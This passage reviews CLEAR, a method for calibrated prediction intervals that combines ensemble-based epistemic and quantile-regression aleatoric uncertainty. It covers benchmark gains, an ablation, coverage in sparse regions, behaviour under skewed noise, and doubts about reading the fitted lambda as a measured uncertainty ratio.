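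Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 real datasets with a coverage target of 95%. In one experiment, a deep ensemble estimated the epistemic uncertainty and simultaneous quantile regression (SQR) estimated the aleatoric uncertainty. The table shows how much CLEAR improved on each method alone. To compare widths fairly, the researchers first rescaled all the intervals to the same coverage on the test data.

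| Measure | Against deep ensemble | Against SQR |
|---|---|---|
| Width at equal coverage | 28.6% narrower | 13.4% narrower |
| Pinball loss | 24.0% lower | 13.7% lower |
| Coverage before rescaling | 0.05% higher | 0.66% lower |

The gains in width barely changed when a conformal correction was first applied to the ensemble and SQR. However, the ensemble was used in this experiment to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the 28.6% doesn't measure the gain over a full Gaussian ensemble, which also predicts the noise.

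In the main experiment, which used other base models, ordinary quantile regression produced intervals 28.3% wider than CLEAR's. Fitting the quantiles to the residuals of the ensemble's prediction instead of to the outcomes cut the difference to 3%, so most of the reduction in width came from this change and not from the second factor. Azizi and colleagues explain that a quantile model that underfits the outcomes can badly distort the noise estimate, while one that underfits the residuals at worst gives the same noise estimate everywhere. The second factor did more for pinball loss, which was still 9.4% higher without it.

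CLEAR's main benefit may be in regions with little data. In simulations with 5,000 cases, quantile regression on the residuals covered too few outcomes far from the bulk of the data, and the ensemble's intervals became too wide there. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the target throughout. But the noise in these simulations was always Gaussian, so they don't test whether the method works under skewed noise.

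CLEAR can in principle produce correct intervals under skewed noise, since $a_{lo}$ and $a_{hi}$ can differ, but the result depends on what $\hat f$ estimates. With exponential noise and no epistemic uncertainty, CLEAR returns the correct 90% interval, 0.05 to 3.00, if $\hat f$ is the median. One variant in the paper uses the conditional mean instead but still measures the distances from the median residual. The interval is therefore off-centre, and $\gamma_1$ has to grow to 1.42 to restore coverage. The interval then runs from 0.09 to 4.27, with 8.6% of outcomes below it and 1.4% above. The calibration step checks only total coverage, so it would not detect this imbalance. Choosing separate factors for the two sides, as with signed residuals, would be a natural remedy.

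The fitted $\lambda$ is also supposed to indicate which kind of uncertainty dominates. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, CLEAR estimated the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty at 0.03 with two input variables and at 7.7 with all of them. With all the variables but only a fifth of the data, the ratio was about 250, and $\lambda$ was 100, the highest value the search allowed. It makes sense that the ratio rises with more variables and less data, but 250 is hard to believe because it would mean that house prices contain almost no noise. The split also counts errors shared by every ensemble member as noise, so $\lambda$ is safer to use as a weight that improves the intervals than as a measurement of what more data could achieve.
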